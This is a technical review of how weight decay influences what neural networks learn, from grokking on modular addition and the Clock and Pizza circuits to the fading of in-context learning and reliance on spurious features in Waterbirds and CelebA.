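More training time can't rescue every run. Pracher and colleagues derive an upper limit on λ from the error that weight decay leaves in a network that has fitted its training data. Their networks learn to match numerical targets, and weight decay keeps the outputs slightly too small. The targets for modular addition are a sum of waves of different frequencies, so the remaining error can be worked out for each wave separately:

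fraction not yet learned = 2λ′ / (Λ + 2λ′)

Here Λ measures how strongly the network's current features can change that part of the output, and λ′ is the weight decay after adjusting for the scale of the loss. If 2λ′ = 1, a wave with strength Λ = 9 has 10% of its target left to learn, and one with strength 1 has 50%. The leftover error strengthens the features for that wave, while weight decay weakens them. In a simplified model with a single wave, the two effects balance at:

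Λ* = −λ′ + √(λ′² + ay)

where y is the size of the wave in the target and a measures how strongly the leftover error builds up the features. Suppose ay = 1 and the network needs a strength of 0.6 to answer unseen pairs correctly. At λ′ = 0.1, the strength rises towards 0.90, so the network eventually generalizes. At λ′ = 1, it can't rise above 0.41, so the network never generalizes, however long it trains.

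The same theory therefore gives a lower and an upper boundary, and only the lower one depends on training time. On the map of 7,560 networks, the upper limit for generalizing is at λ = 0.0007, slightly below the limit for fitting the training data. Pracher and colleagues calculated the generalization limit from a curve fitted to the map, not from measurements of the features.

They tested one part of the mechanism more directly, on addition modulo 97. For the first 3,000 steps, they pushed the features of 40 networks towards those of a trained network. They compared these with 40 networks that had the same starting weights and data but no push. The pushed networks reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. This supports the claim that the growth of suitable features determines the delay, but it doesn't test the upper limit.

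Other sweeps also found failures at strong decay. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the four-layer networks trained fastest at λ = 0.001, but at 0.002 none of them reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. Networks can still learn the task at λ = 0.002, since four of five two-layer networks generalized there with a lower learning rate. For four-layer networks with the same width and learning rate as those two-layer networks, the outcome depended on the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit). Two of five generalized with ReLU and three of five with tanh, but none with GELU, a smoother version of ReLU.

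At λ = 10, Verma's transformers failed by collapsing, meaning that all their attention heads (the parallel units that combine information from different input positions) produced identical patterns. At λ = 1, transformers with 0.82 million parameters generalized reliably, but those with 85 million collapsed within 3,000 epochs.

A network that has generalized can also stop generalizing if training continues. Verma trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four values of λ. At the end, all five networks with λ = 0.1 still generalized, as did four at 0.5, three at 1 and four at 2. In one run of the same length at λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46% after the network had generalized. Five runs per value are too few to show that stronger decay makes such losses more likely.

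### Why the best value of λ differs between studies

The best λ tested in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* was 0.001 for the networks trained with gradient descent and 5 for transformers trained with AdamW. The paper attributes this 5,000-fold difference to the way AdamW scales gradients. Much of it, however, comes from the learning rate and momentum, which also affect how much each weight shrinks per step. The learning rate was 0.03 for gradient descent and 0.001 for AdamW. Gradient descent also used a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the long-run effect of an L2 penalty by about ten because each step carries over nine tenths of the previous one. Weight decay therefore removed about 0.03% of each weight per step in the gradient-descent networks and 0.5% in the transformers, or about 17 times as much.

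The effect of a given λ varies even with the same optimizer, learning rate and modulus. At λ = 0.1, Verma's transformers generalized after about 10,000 steps, and those that learned addition and multiplication together took about 98,000. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, where transformers trained on only 20% of the pairs, the delay was about 203,000 steps. A recommended range for λ is therefore of little use unless it specifies the architecture, amount of data and training length.

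### Clock and Pizza: two ways to add

None of these sweeps tests whether networks learn different general methods at different values of λ. The best-known example of a setting that does select between general methods is in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two main methods, both of which can add every pair correctly.

Both methods place the numbers around a circle. For a modulus p, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. The Clock method adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock, where p = 12 and k = 1, adding 10 and 3 means adding 300° and 90°. The result, 390°, is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin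 x sin y. A transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each input position contributes, can do this multiplication.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. For example, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both equal 4 on a clock, and both midpoints lie towards 2 o'clock. The pair 8 + 8 also equals 4, but its midpoint lies at 8 o'clock, in the opposite direction. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions as the same, which it can do with absolute values. For a midpoint at angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which is the same for t and t + 180°. Ordinary ReLU layers can compute absolute values, so this method doesn't need attention.

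For each candidate answer c, the logits at one frequency are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas are highest when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on the distance between the two inputs. On the 12-hour clock, it is 1 when the inputs are equal, 0.87 when they differ by 2, and 0 when they differ by 6. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish their sums. Networks avoid this problem by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite each other at one frequency usually aren't at another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 33%, compared with 91% with three circles.

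The difference in the formulas provides two tests:

- Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference, a − b, with how much it varies overall. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as in the Pizza method. A typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85.
- Gradient symmetry measures whether changing either input's representation has the same effect on the logits. It should for Pizza, which averages the inputs, but generally not for Clock, which multiplies them. The same two networks scored 99% and 33%.

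Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and its "attention rate" to find out what determines which method it learns. At a rate of 1 the transformer uses its learned attention, and at 0 it gives every position equal weight. Networks usually learned Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. The switch occurred at higher rates in wider networks, probably because their linear layers are more powerful. Some networks seemed to combine the methods. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy used circular representations.

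This is good evidence that a setting can select a method without changing accuracy, but it doesn't show the effect of weight decay strength, because Zhong and colleagues used AdamW with λ = 2 throughout. Early in training, Pizza networks develop extra circles that help with opposite pairs, and the researchers suspect that weight decay later prunes them. In one network trained for 600 epochs, removing such a circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, but removing them from a fully trained network left accuracy at 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues also saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early in the training of a network with full attention and then fade. Stopping training early might therefore affect which method researchers find, even if λ stays the same.

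McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for instance, several leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

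In McCracken and colleagues' account, each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other sets, and adding the contributions of all the neurons singles out the right answer. They prove that, if neurons behave like simple waves, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They tested the account in networks with one to four layers, including the Clock and Pizza designs. In most settings, they could replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, although later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

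The disagreement is mostly about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues themselves compare the two circuits to different programs for the same search procedure. Clock multiplies its inputs and Pizza averages them, but fully trained networks of both types give the same answer for every possible pair of inputs, so choosing between them is unlike choosing between an intended rule and a proxy.

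### The same method in more or fewer neurons

How weight decay enters the update can also change how many neurons a network uses. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, using Adam with an L2 penalty and setting both η and λ to 0.001. They measured the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer as:

N = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the norm of the weights leading out of neuron j. If all 256 neurons have equal outgoing weights, N is 256. If half have equal weights and the rest have none, N is 128. The ordinary networks had an effective number of about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused.

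The researchers then rescaled each first-layer neuron's gradient to the layer's average size, without changing its direction. This raised the effective number to about 254 and lowered test accuracy slightly, from 0.998 to 0.976. The effect was about as large when they measured what each neuron contributed to the output. Participation, measured by removing neurons one at a time, rose from 42% of the layer to 80%.

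Both kinds of network found the right answer with the same Fourier-based method, which places numbers on circles at several frequencies. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every case, so none of them had learned the Pizza algorithm. For both kinds, a wave formula fitted to the training logits correctly answered every unseen pair, but it explained only 57% of the variation in the ordinary networks' logits and 42% in the equalized ones.

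This happens because Adam rescales an L2 penalty together with the gradient. If a neuron's gradient is small compared with the penalty term λw, Adam still takes a step of normal size, and that step mostly shrinks the neuron's weights. To check this, Sager and colleagues adjusted only each neuron's weight decay, which again raised the effective number to about 254. When they scaled the gradient and the weight decay by the same factor, it stayed at about 147. The effective number therefore depends on the size of a neuron's gradient relative to its weight decay.

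AdamW's weight decay avoids this rescaling, and ordinary AdamW networks had an effective number of about 233 even without equalization. In a language model with 30 million parameters, about 24% of the neurons in the feedforward layers were nearly unused after training with Adam and an L2 penalty, compared with 0.9% after training with AdamW.

Changing the strength of the penalty had a smaller effect. At each of three learning rates, tripling λ from 0.001 to 0.003 reduced the effective number of neurons by 10 to 21. All of these networks generalized, so stronger weight decay here changed how many neurons the networks used, but not whether they memorized or learned a general method. The range of λ was small, though.

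Spreading the computation over more neurons made the networks more robust to damage. Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal would hurt test accuracy most. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 removals in the ordinary networks and 61 in the equalized ones. But the ordinary networks were easier to compress. Starting with the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights, the researchers could remove 62% of neurons from the ordinary networks and 20% from the equalized ones while keeping accuracy above 90%.

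The ordinary networks also adapted faster to subtraction, which uses the same frequencies as addition. They reached 90% test accuracy after 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the equalized networks and 1,410 for new networks trained from scratch. Much of this advantage came from their spare neurons, since removing these before retraining increased the time to about 1,200 epochs. Earlier training slowed both kinds of network on multiplication, which doesn't share addition's frequencies. The ordinary networks took 1,800 epochs and the equalized ones 1,940, while new networks took 1,200.

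## Reading examples in the prompt or recalling them from the weights

In modular addition, networks usually memorize first and generalize later. Transformers can also change in the opposite direction, from a flexible strategy to one that relies on stored answers. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on a task that either strategy can solve. In-context learning appeared first and then faded, but an L2 penalty made it last. Later work found that a penalty can also make in-context learning fade, depending on which weights it shrinks.

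### Telling the two strategies apart

The task uses images of handwritten characters, and each character has a fixed number as its label. The prompt contains eight labeled images and then a ninth, the query, whose label the network has to give. Three of the eight examples show the same character as the query, usually in a different drawing. The network can copy the label from a matching example or recall it from its weights.

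Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so the researchers test the network on sequences where they come apart. Suppose that character X always has the label 23 in training and character Y always has 24. If the query is X, the strategies answer as follows:

| Sequence | Examples in the prompt | Answer from the prompt | Answer from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X with 23, Y with 24, two others | 23 | 23 |
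| In-context test | X and Y with the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random | the label next to X | 23 (wrong) |
| In-weights test | Other characters with their usual labels | none available | 23 |
| Swapped labels | X with 24, Y with 23 | 24 | 23 |

Chance accuracy is 50% on the in-context test, because the researchers compare only the scores for 0 and 1. On the in-weights test it is 1 in 1,600.

Singh, Chan and colleagues trained their default 12-layer network on 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, using Adam for up to 50 million steps and two random seeds. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then slowly declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and in-context learning had looked permanent.

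The decline occurred at every network depth tested, and when word-fragment representations from LLaMA language models replaced the images. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports a similar slow decline in a different classification task, with five classes and 30 examples per prompt.

Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that a network abandons copying, even though it works, because the copy can never be quite exact. Attention always gives some weight to examples that don't match, which adds a little noise to the copied label. This noise limits how confident the network can be, and the cross-entropy loss keeps falling with more confidence in the correct answers even at 100% accuracy. Labels stored in the weights don't have this limit. They had not tested this explanation in 2023, but a later experiment supports it.

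### What the L2 penalty changed

Weight decay helps networks grok, so Singh, Chan and colleagues asked whether regularization would also preserve in-context learning, which they regard as the more general of the two strategies. They used an L2 penalty rather than decoupled weight decay.

| Strength of the L2 penalty | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rises, then fades | rises slowly |
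| Above 0, up to about 0.0001 | fades more slowly as the penalty increases, until it no longer fades during the run | rises slightly, then fades |
| Above 0.0001 | fades again | never rises above zero |

They conclude that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights than the in-weights circuit. This fits the efficiency account of grokking, with copying labels from the prompt as the general circuit and storing them in the weights as the memorizing one. The evidence is indirect, though, because they inferred the difference in weight size from the sweep instead of measuring each circuit's weights.

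In the middle of the range of penalty strengths, the network probably did change which strategy it favored, because in-weights accuracy rose and then fell. A penalty that only slowed training could also make in-context learning seem to last, but it would not explain that rise and fall. Above 0.0001, the penalty damaged both strategies, much as very strong weight decay stops networks from learning modular addition.

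When in-context learning lasted under the penalty, the network did little or no in-weights learning. Of the methods tried, only stopping training at the right time kept both.

### A model in which the penalty has the opposite effect

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) describes a simpler task in which a penalty makes in-context learning fade. Each item is a random list of numbers with one of two labels. The prompt contains 100 labeled items, including an exact copy of the query.

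They model the network as two parts whose logits add. The feedforward layers, which process each position separately, store labels. The attention layer finds the matching item and copies its label. Once the network has learned to copy, a single number, w, describes how strongly the copied label counts. If the penalty applies only to w, the loss is approximately:

L ≈ c · e^(−w) + (λ_w/2) · w²

Here λ_w is the strength of the penalty on w, and c measures how much the feedforward layers still have to memorize, so c starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as they store the labels. The loss pushes w up with force c · e^(−w), and the penalty pulls it down with force λ_w · w. The table shows where the two forces balance when λ_w = 0.001.

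| Left to memorize (c) | Strength of copying (w) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

In-context learning therefore fades in four steps:

1. The network learns to copy. This removes most of the loss, so memorization becomes very slow.
2. The penalty stops w from growing indefinitely. A small loss remains, and the feedforward layers gradually reduce it by storing labels.
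3. As they store more labels, the network gains less from copying. The upward force on w weakens, but the penalty stays the same.
4. The balance point for w moves towards zero, and copying disappears once c is about as small as λ_w.

If λ_w is zero, w keeps growing and in-context learning never fades in this model. Nguyen and Reddy's simulation used a penalty of 0.001 on the attention parameters and only 10⁻¹⁰ on the feedforward weights, so storing labels added almost nothing to the total penalty.

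They found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer. In-context learning faded when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feedforward weights, and a larger attention penalty made it fade sooner. Under weak penalties, some runs ended before any decline was visible. They did not derive their simplified model from the transformer, but it also correctly predicted how the losses on the in-context and in-weights tests would change together during the decline.

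### Why it matters which weights the penalty shrinks

The two results are compatible because a penalty discourages whichever strategy relies on the weights it shrinks. The earlier calculation for general and memorizing circuits shows how the effect of regularization can reverse when each strategy has its own penalty. The numbers are again only illustrative.

Let w be the part of the correct logit that comes from copying and m the part that comes from stored labels. Suppose that copying adds λ_a · w² to the loss and storage adds 4λ_s · m², where λ_a and λ_s are the penalties on the attention and storage weights. Storage is then four times as expensive when the penalties are equal. For a fixed total logit, the cheapest combination satisfies:

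w/m = 4λ_s/λ_a

| Penalty | Share of the logit from copying |
|---|---|
| Equal on all weights | 80% |
| Ten times stronger on attention weights | 29% |
| Only on attention weights | 0% |
| Only on storage weights | 100% |

λ cancels as before if the penalties are equal, but if they differ, the network can learn even the less efficient strategy. Knowing only that a network has "more regularization" is therefore not enough to predict which strategy it will use.

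Singh, Chan and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of their network at a time. In-context learning lasted longer when they applied it to the feedforward layers or the image encoder, but still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. The longer duration is good evidence that storing answers in the weights competes with copying them from the prompt. The attention-layer result is less informative, because in-context learning fades in their networks even without weight decay.

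The division between attention and storage is also less clear in larger networks. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a copied label may pass through feedforward layers before it reaches the output. A penalty on those layers could then slow down both strategies, so the effect of a single network-wide penalty is hard to predict.

### A late strategy that still uses the prompt

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaces in-context learning. They trained a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers on 12,800 characters, with two labeled examples in each prompt. After in-context learning faded, the network's accuracy on the in-weights test was only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing.

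The network did much better when the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even next to the wrong character, choosing the correct one of the two labels 98.7% of the time. It had learned which label belongs to which character, but could use this knowledge only to choose between labels in the prompt. The researchers call this hybrid context-constrained in-weights learning.

The hybrid shares much of its circuit with in-context learning. In both, attention heads in the second layer find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. The difference lies in the first layer:

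- For in-context learning, each label collects information from the image before it. The second layer can then look for the label whose image matches the query.
- For the hybrid strategy, each label attends mostly to itself. The second layer then looks for the label that belonged to the query's character during training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different points in the same training run. When they replaced the second layer of earlier networks with the final one, the networks behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at a given point in training, the strategy stopped changing, so the switch happens in that layer.

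Sharing a layer also helps in-context learning develop. When the researchers randomized the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made very slow progress. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid was fully formed, in-context learning didn't appear even on data that allowed both strategies. The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

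This complicates the efficiency account of the L2 sweep, in which the strategies are separate circuits, each with its own weights. Here both strategies use the same second-layer weights. The in-weights test also can't detect the hybrid, because it removes the correct label from the prompt, so low in-weights accuracy in the 2023 sweep doesn't rule the hybrid out. The evidence that in-context learning survived is stronger, since neither stored labels nor the hybrid would help with random labels of 0 and 1.

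Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues describe the competition with a simplified loss:

L = (L_context + μ) · L_hybrid + competition

L_context and L_hybrid are the errors of the two strategies, and the last term penalizes keeping both first-layer roles. Apart from that term, reducing L_hybrid to zero removes all the loss, while reducing L_context to zero leaves μ · L_hybrid. If μ is above zero, the network therefore eventually uses the hybrid strategy. If μ is zero, either strategy can remove this loss, so the network uses the one it learns faster, which is in-context learning.

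This suggested that in-context learning would last if copying worked as well as recall. To test this, the researchers used the query image itself as the matching example in the prompt. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer design from 2023. These results support the earlier suggestion that imperfect matching causes the decline.

It may also explain why, without a penalty, in-context learning fades in the 2023 networks but not in Nguyen and Reddy's model. That model's prompts always contain an exact copy of the query, so copying has no built-in disadvantage, and a penalty on attention may be needed to create one.

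### Data diversity as a separate influence

How long in-context learning lasts also depends on the data, and not only on the number of examples. In the 2023 experiments, adding characters raised its peak and slowed its decline. Increasing the drawings per character from 10 to 20 also raised the peak but made the decline steeper.

Singh, Chan and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images each. In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. They suggest that labels take longer to memorize when there are more characters because each one appears less often. Making some characters much more common than others, as some words are in natural language, also delayed the decline. But when the imbalance was extreme, in-context learning never appeared.

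Nguyen and Reddy found a sharp threshold at about 10,000 different items in their task. The transformer memorized the items' labels when there were far fewer and learned to copy labels from the prompt when there were far more. Near the threshold, runs with different random seeds usually ended with one strategy or the other rather than a mixture.

Separate tests showed that the network's feedforward layers could store sets of this size, so it had not run out of room to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy explain the threshold as a race between memorizing and learning to copy. The time to memorize K items grows roughly as K^0.7, while the time to learn copying is proportional to the length of the prompt. If memorization finishes first, too little loss remains for the network to learn copying. Their theory predicts that the threshold grows as the prompt length to the power 1.43, and they measured 1.41.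 Unlike the critical dataset size in grokking, this threshold depends on how fast the network learns each strategy.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a more general account based on a trade-off between loss and complexity. One of their tasks involves urns that contain different proportions of colored balls. Each training sequence consists of draws from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball. They compare the network with two ideal strategies:

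- The memorizing predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns. It uses the draws to judge which urn is likely.
- The generalizing predictor allows for any urn. It counts the balls of each color, adds one to each count, and converts the counts into proportions.

Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and the prompt shows three red balls and one blue. The memorizing predictor puts almost all its probability on the 90% urn and gives an 89% chance of red. The generalizing predictor gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. The 89% prediction is better if the urn is one of the two from training, but 67% is much closer if it is a new urn with 70% red balls.

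Unlike the fitting solutions for modular addition, these predictors don't fit the training data equally well. The memorizing predictor usually has the lower loss, but it is more complex because it has to store every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues express the balance as:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing a program for each predictor together with the data it needs, then raising the compressed size to the power β. They fit α, β and γ to the trained networks. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing one.

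As an example with made-up values, let α = 0.5, γ · ΔL = 0.02 and ΔK = 4.

| Training steps (N) | Loss term | η | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 6 | 2 | 88% |

Complexity matters most at first, so the network generalizes. The memorizing predictor's advantage in loss grows with training and eventually outweighs its extra complexity. More tasks make this predictor more complex and can also reduce its advantage, since a large collection of urns covers most possible proportions. If ΔK doubled to 8 and ΔL halved, the network would reach the 50% point after 640,000 steps instead of 40,000. If ΔL fell close to zero, generalization could last indefinitely.

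The formula predicts the behavior of trained transformers well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested 72 combinations of task type, network width and prompt length, each with 11 training runs that used between 4 and 4,096 tasks. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in linear regression, agreed with the networks 92% of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them in the urn task. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of training steps and number of tasks, and checked the predictions on the rest.

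The formula doesn't cover the start of training, when a network follows neither predictor, and the comparisons used sequences from the training tasks instead of new ones. In three classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the generalizing program's size by five to get a good fit. Compressed program size is only a rough guide to what is difficult for a transformer. Wider feedforward layers made networks memorize more, which the formula could match only with a smaller fitted value of β.

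Weight decay doesn't appear in the formula as a separate term. Wurgaft and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate, instead of adding weight decay, to observe the change to memorizing with 256 and 512 urns. This took up to 10 million steps, and the change came later than predicted. In linear regression, lowering the learning rate sped up the change to memorizing when the rate had first risen over 500 steps, but not when it had risen over 5,000.

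Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, give further evidence that diversity can matter without weight decay. They derived exact equations for training a simplified attention model on linear regression, with a different task in each training prompt. With λ = 0.01 and ten-dimensional inputs, 10 prompts led to memorization and rising test loss, while 100 prompts led to falling test loss. An even simpler version with λ = 0 also changed from memorizing to generalizing as the number of prompts increased. But each new prompt added both a task and a training example, so this experiment can't separate the effect of diversity from that of more data.

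## Weight decay and reliance on misleading features

Weight decay favors a general rule over memorized answers when the general rule needs smaller weights. For the same reason, it can favor a misleading feature over the one the network is meant to learn. If a network trained to identify birds can detect the background of a photograph with smaller weights than it needs to detect the bird, weight decay pushes it towards relying on the background. How much it relies on the background depends largely on how many training photographs have a background that suggests the wrong bird.

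### A linear model with two features

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how this works. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. The core feature x₁ always equals y. The spurious feature x₂ is 3 or −3, and its sign usually matches the label. Because x₂ is three times as large as x₁ in magnitude, it can contribute as much to the output with a third of the weight.

The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Training minimizes the squared error plus an L2 penalty, here without the factor of ½:

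average of (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Let a = w₁ be the contribution of the core feature and s = 3w₂ the contribution of the spurious one. The output, signed so that a negative value is a wrong answer, is a + s when the features agree and a − s when they disagree. The penalty becomes λ(a² + s²/9).

Suppose first that the features always agree in training. The model then minimizes:

(1 − a − s)² + λ(a² + s²/9)

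Setting the derivatives for a and s to zero gives 1 − a − s = λa and 1 − a − s = λs/9, so s = 9a. The solution is a = 1/(10 + λ) and s = 9/(10 + λ). Stronger weight decay shrinks the output, but the spurious feature supplies 90% of it at every λ, and the model gets every counterexample wrong.

Now suppose that the features agree in 95% of the training examples:

0.95(1 − a − s)² + 0.05(1 − a + s)² + λ(a² + s²/9)

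The derivatives give two equations, in which 0.9 is 0.95 − 0.05:

(1 + λ)a + 0.9s = 1

0.9a + (1 + λ/9)s = 0.9

Their solution is:

a = (0.19 + λ/9)/D and s = 0.9λ/D, where D = (1 + λ)(1 + λ/9) − 0.81

| λ | Core contribution (a) | Spurious contribution (s) | Output when the features agree | Output on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
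| 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.85 | −0.42 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.34 |

Without weight decay, the counterexamples make the model ignore the spurious feature completely. As λ rises, training increasingly favors smaller weights over fitting the rare counterexamples. The model gets them wrong when s is larger than a, which happens when 0.9λ > 0.19 + λ/9, or λ is above about 0.24. Training accuracy then drops from 100% to 95%, so the model no longer fits its training data. It still scores 95% on test data with the same mix of examples, so its reliance on the spurious feature could easily go unnoticed.

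The result depends on the sizes of the features. If the spurious feature also had size 1, s would stay below a at every λ, and the model would classify all the counterexamples correctly. Weight decay favors features that can produce a large output from small weights, whether or not they are spurious.

### Reliance on spurious features in regression

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a similar result for linear regression with many core and spurious features. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one, for example changing a boat on blue water to a truck on the same water. They then calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". In the two-feature model, this covariance is 0.9s.

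With more training examples than features and no penalty, the covariance is zero on average. It rises as λ increases, then eventually falls back towards zero because a very strong penalty shrinks all the model's outputs. In experiments, it rose until λ was about 1 for synthetic data and about 10 for images of digits whose color correlated with the digit.

They also prove that, with enough data, the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still increases with λ. Some regularization reduces the error from noisy training labels, and the spurious feature helps predict labels while the correlation holds. A developer who chooses λ by ordinary test loss would therefore accept some reliance on the spurious feature and notice the harm only on counterexamples.

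Turning weight decay off doesn't always remove this reliance. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer neural networks that still relied heavily on spurious features when λ was close to zero. To explain this, they analyze a simpler network with a very wide, random first layer that never changes. Its predictions match those of linear regression with an effective penalty:

effective λ = (2d/n) · r + c · λ

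Here 2d is the number of input features, n is the number of training examples, r measures how nonlinear the network's units are, and c is a constant that shrinks as the network gets wider. The first term is positive even when λ is zero. With 800 input features and 2,000 examples, the effective penalty was about 0.05 for a network with tanh units, a common nonlinear type, and 0.005 for one with nearly linear units. At λ = 0, the tanh network relied on spurious features, while the nearly linear one hardly did. The proof doesn't cover networks that learn their own features.

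### Rare misleading patterns

Weight decay has the opposite effect on a misleading pattern that appears in only a few training examples. Suppose that a pattern of size 3 appears in a fraction γ of the examples, and that the other features leave an error e on them. Minimizing γ(e − s)² + λs²/9 gives:

s = e · γ/(γ + λ/9)

At λ = 0.1, the model uses a pattern that appears in every example to remove 99% of the error. If the pattern appears in only one example in a thousand, the model removes 8%. The penalty for a weight of a given size is the same in both cases, but using the rare pattern reduces the average loss much less.

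Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few images of one class in data sets with 50,000 or 60,000 training examples. They counted how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 10 percentage points. For the strongest noise pattern, one to three training examples with the pattern were enough to produce a clear effect.

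On images of clothing, a suitable amount of weight decay weakened the association and improved accuracy on images with the pattern, while barely reducing ordinary accuracy. Weight decay never removed the association completely. These patterns are more like memorized answers than like the backgrounds of bird photographs, because a network gains little from storing each one.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

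The best-known experiment on weight decay and common spurious features is in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It uses the Waterbirds data set, which the researchers made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

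They compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimize over w: max over groups g of L_g(w)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss and scales the update by those weights. Developers therefore have to know which group every training example belongs to.

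The second data set, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. For both tasks, Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet50, a standard image network, already trained on other photographs. The standard L2 penalty was 0.0001, and the strong one was 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.

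| Data | Training method | L2 penalty | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | Strong | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | Standard | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | Strong | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | Standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
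| CelebA | Ordinary | Strong | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | Standard | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | Strong | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |

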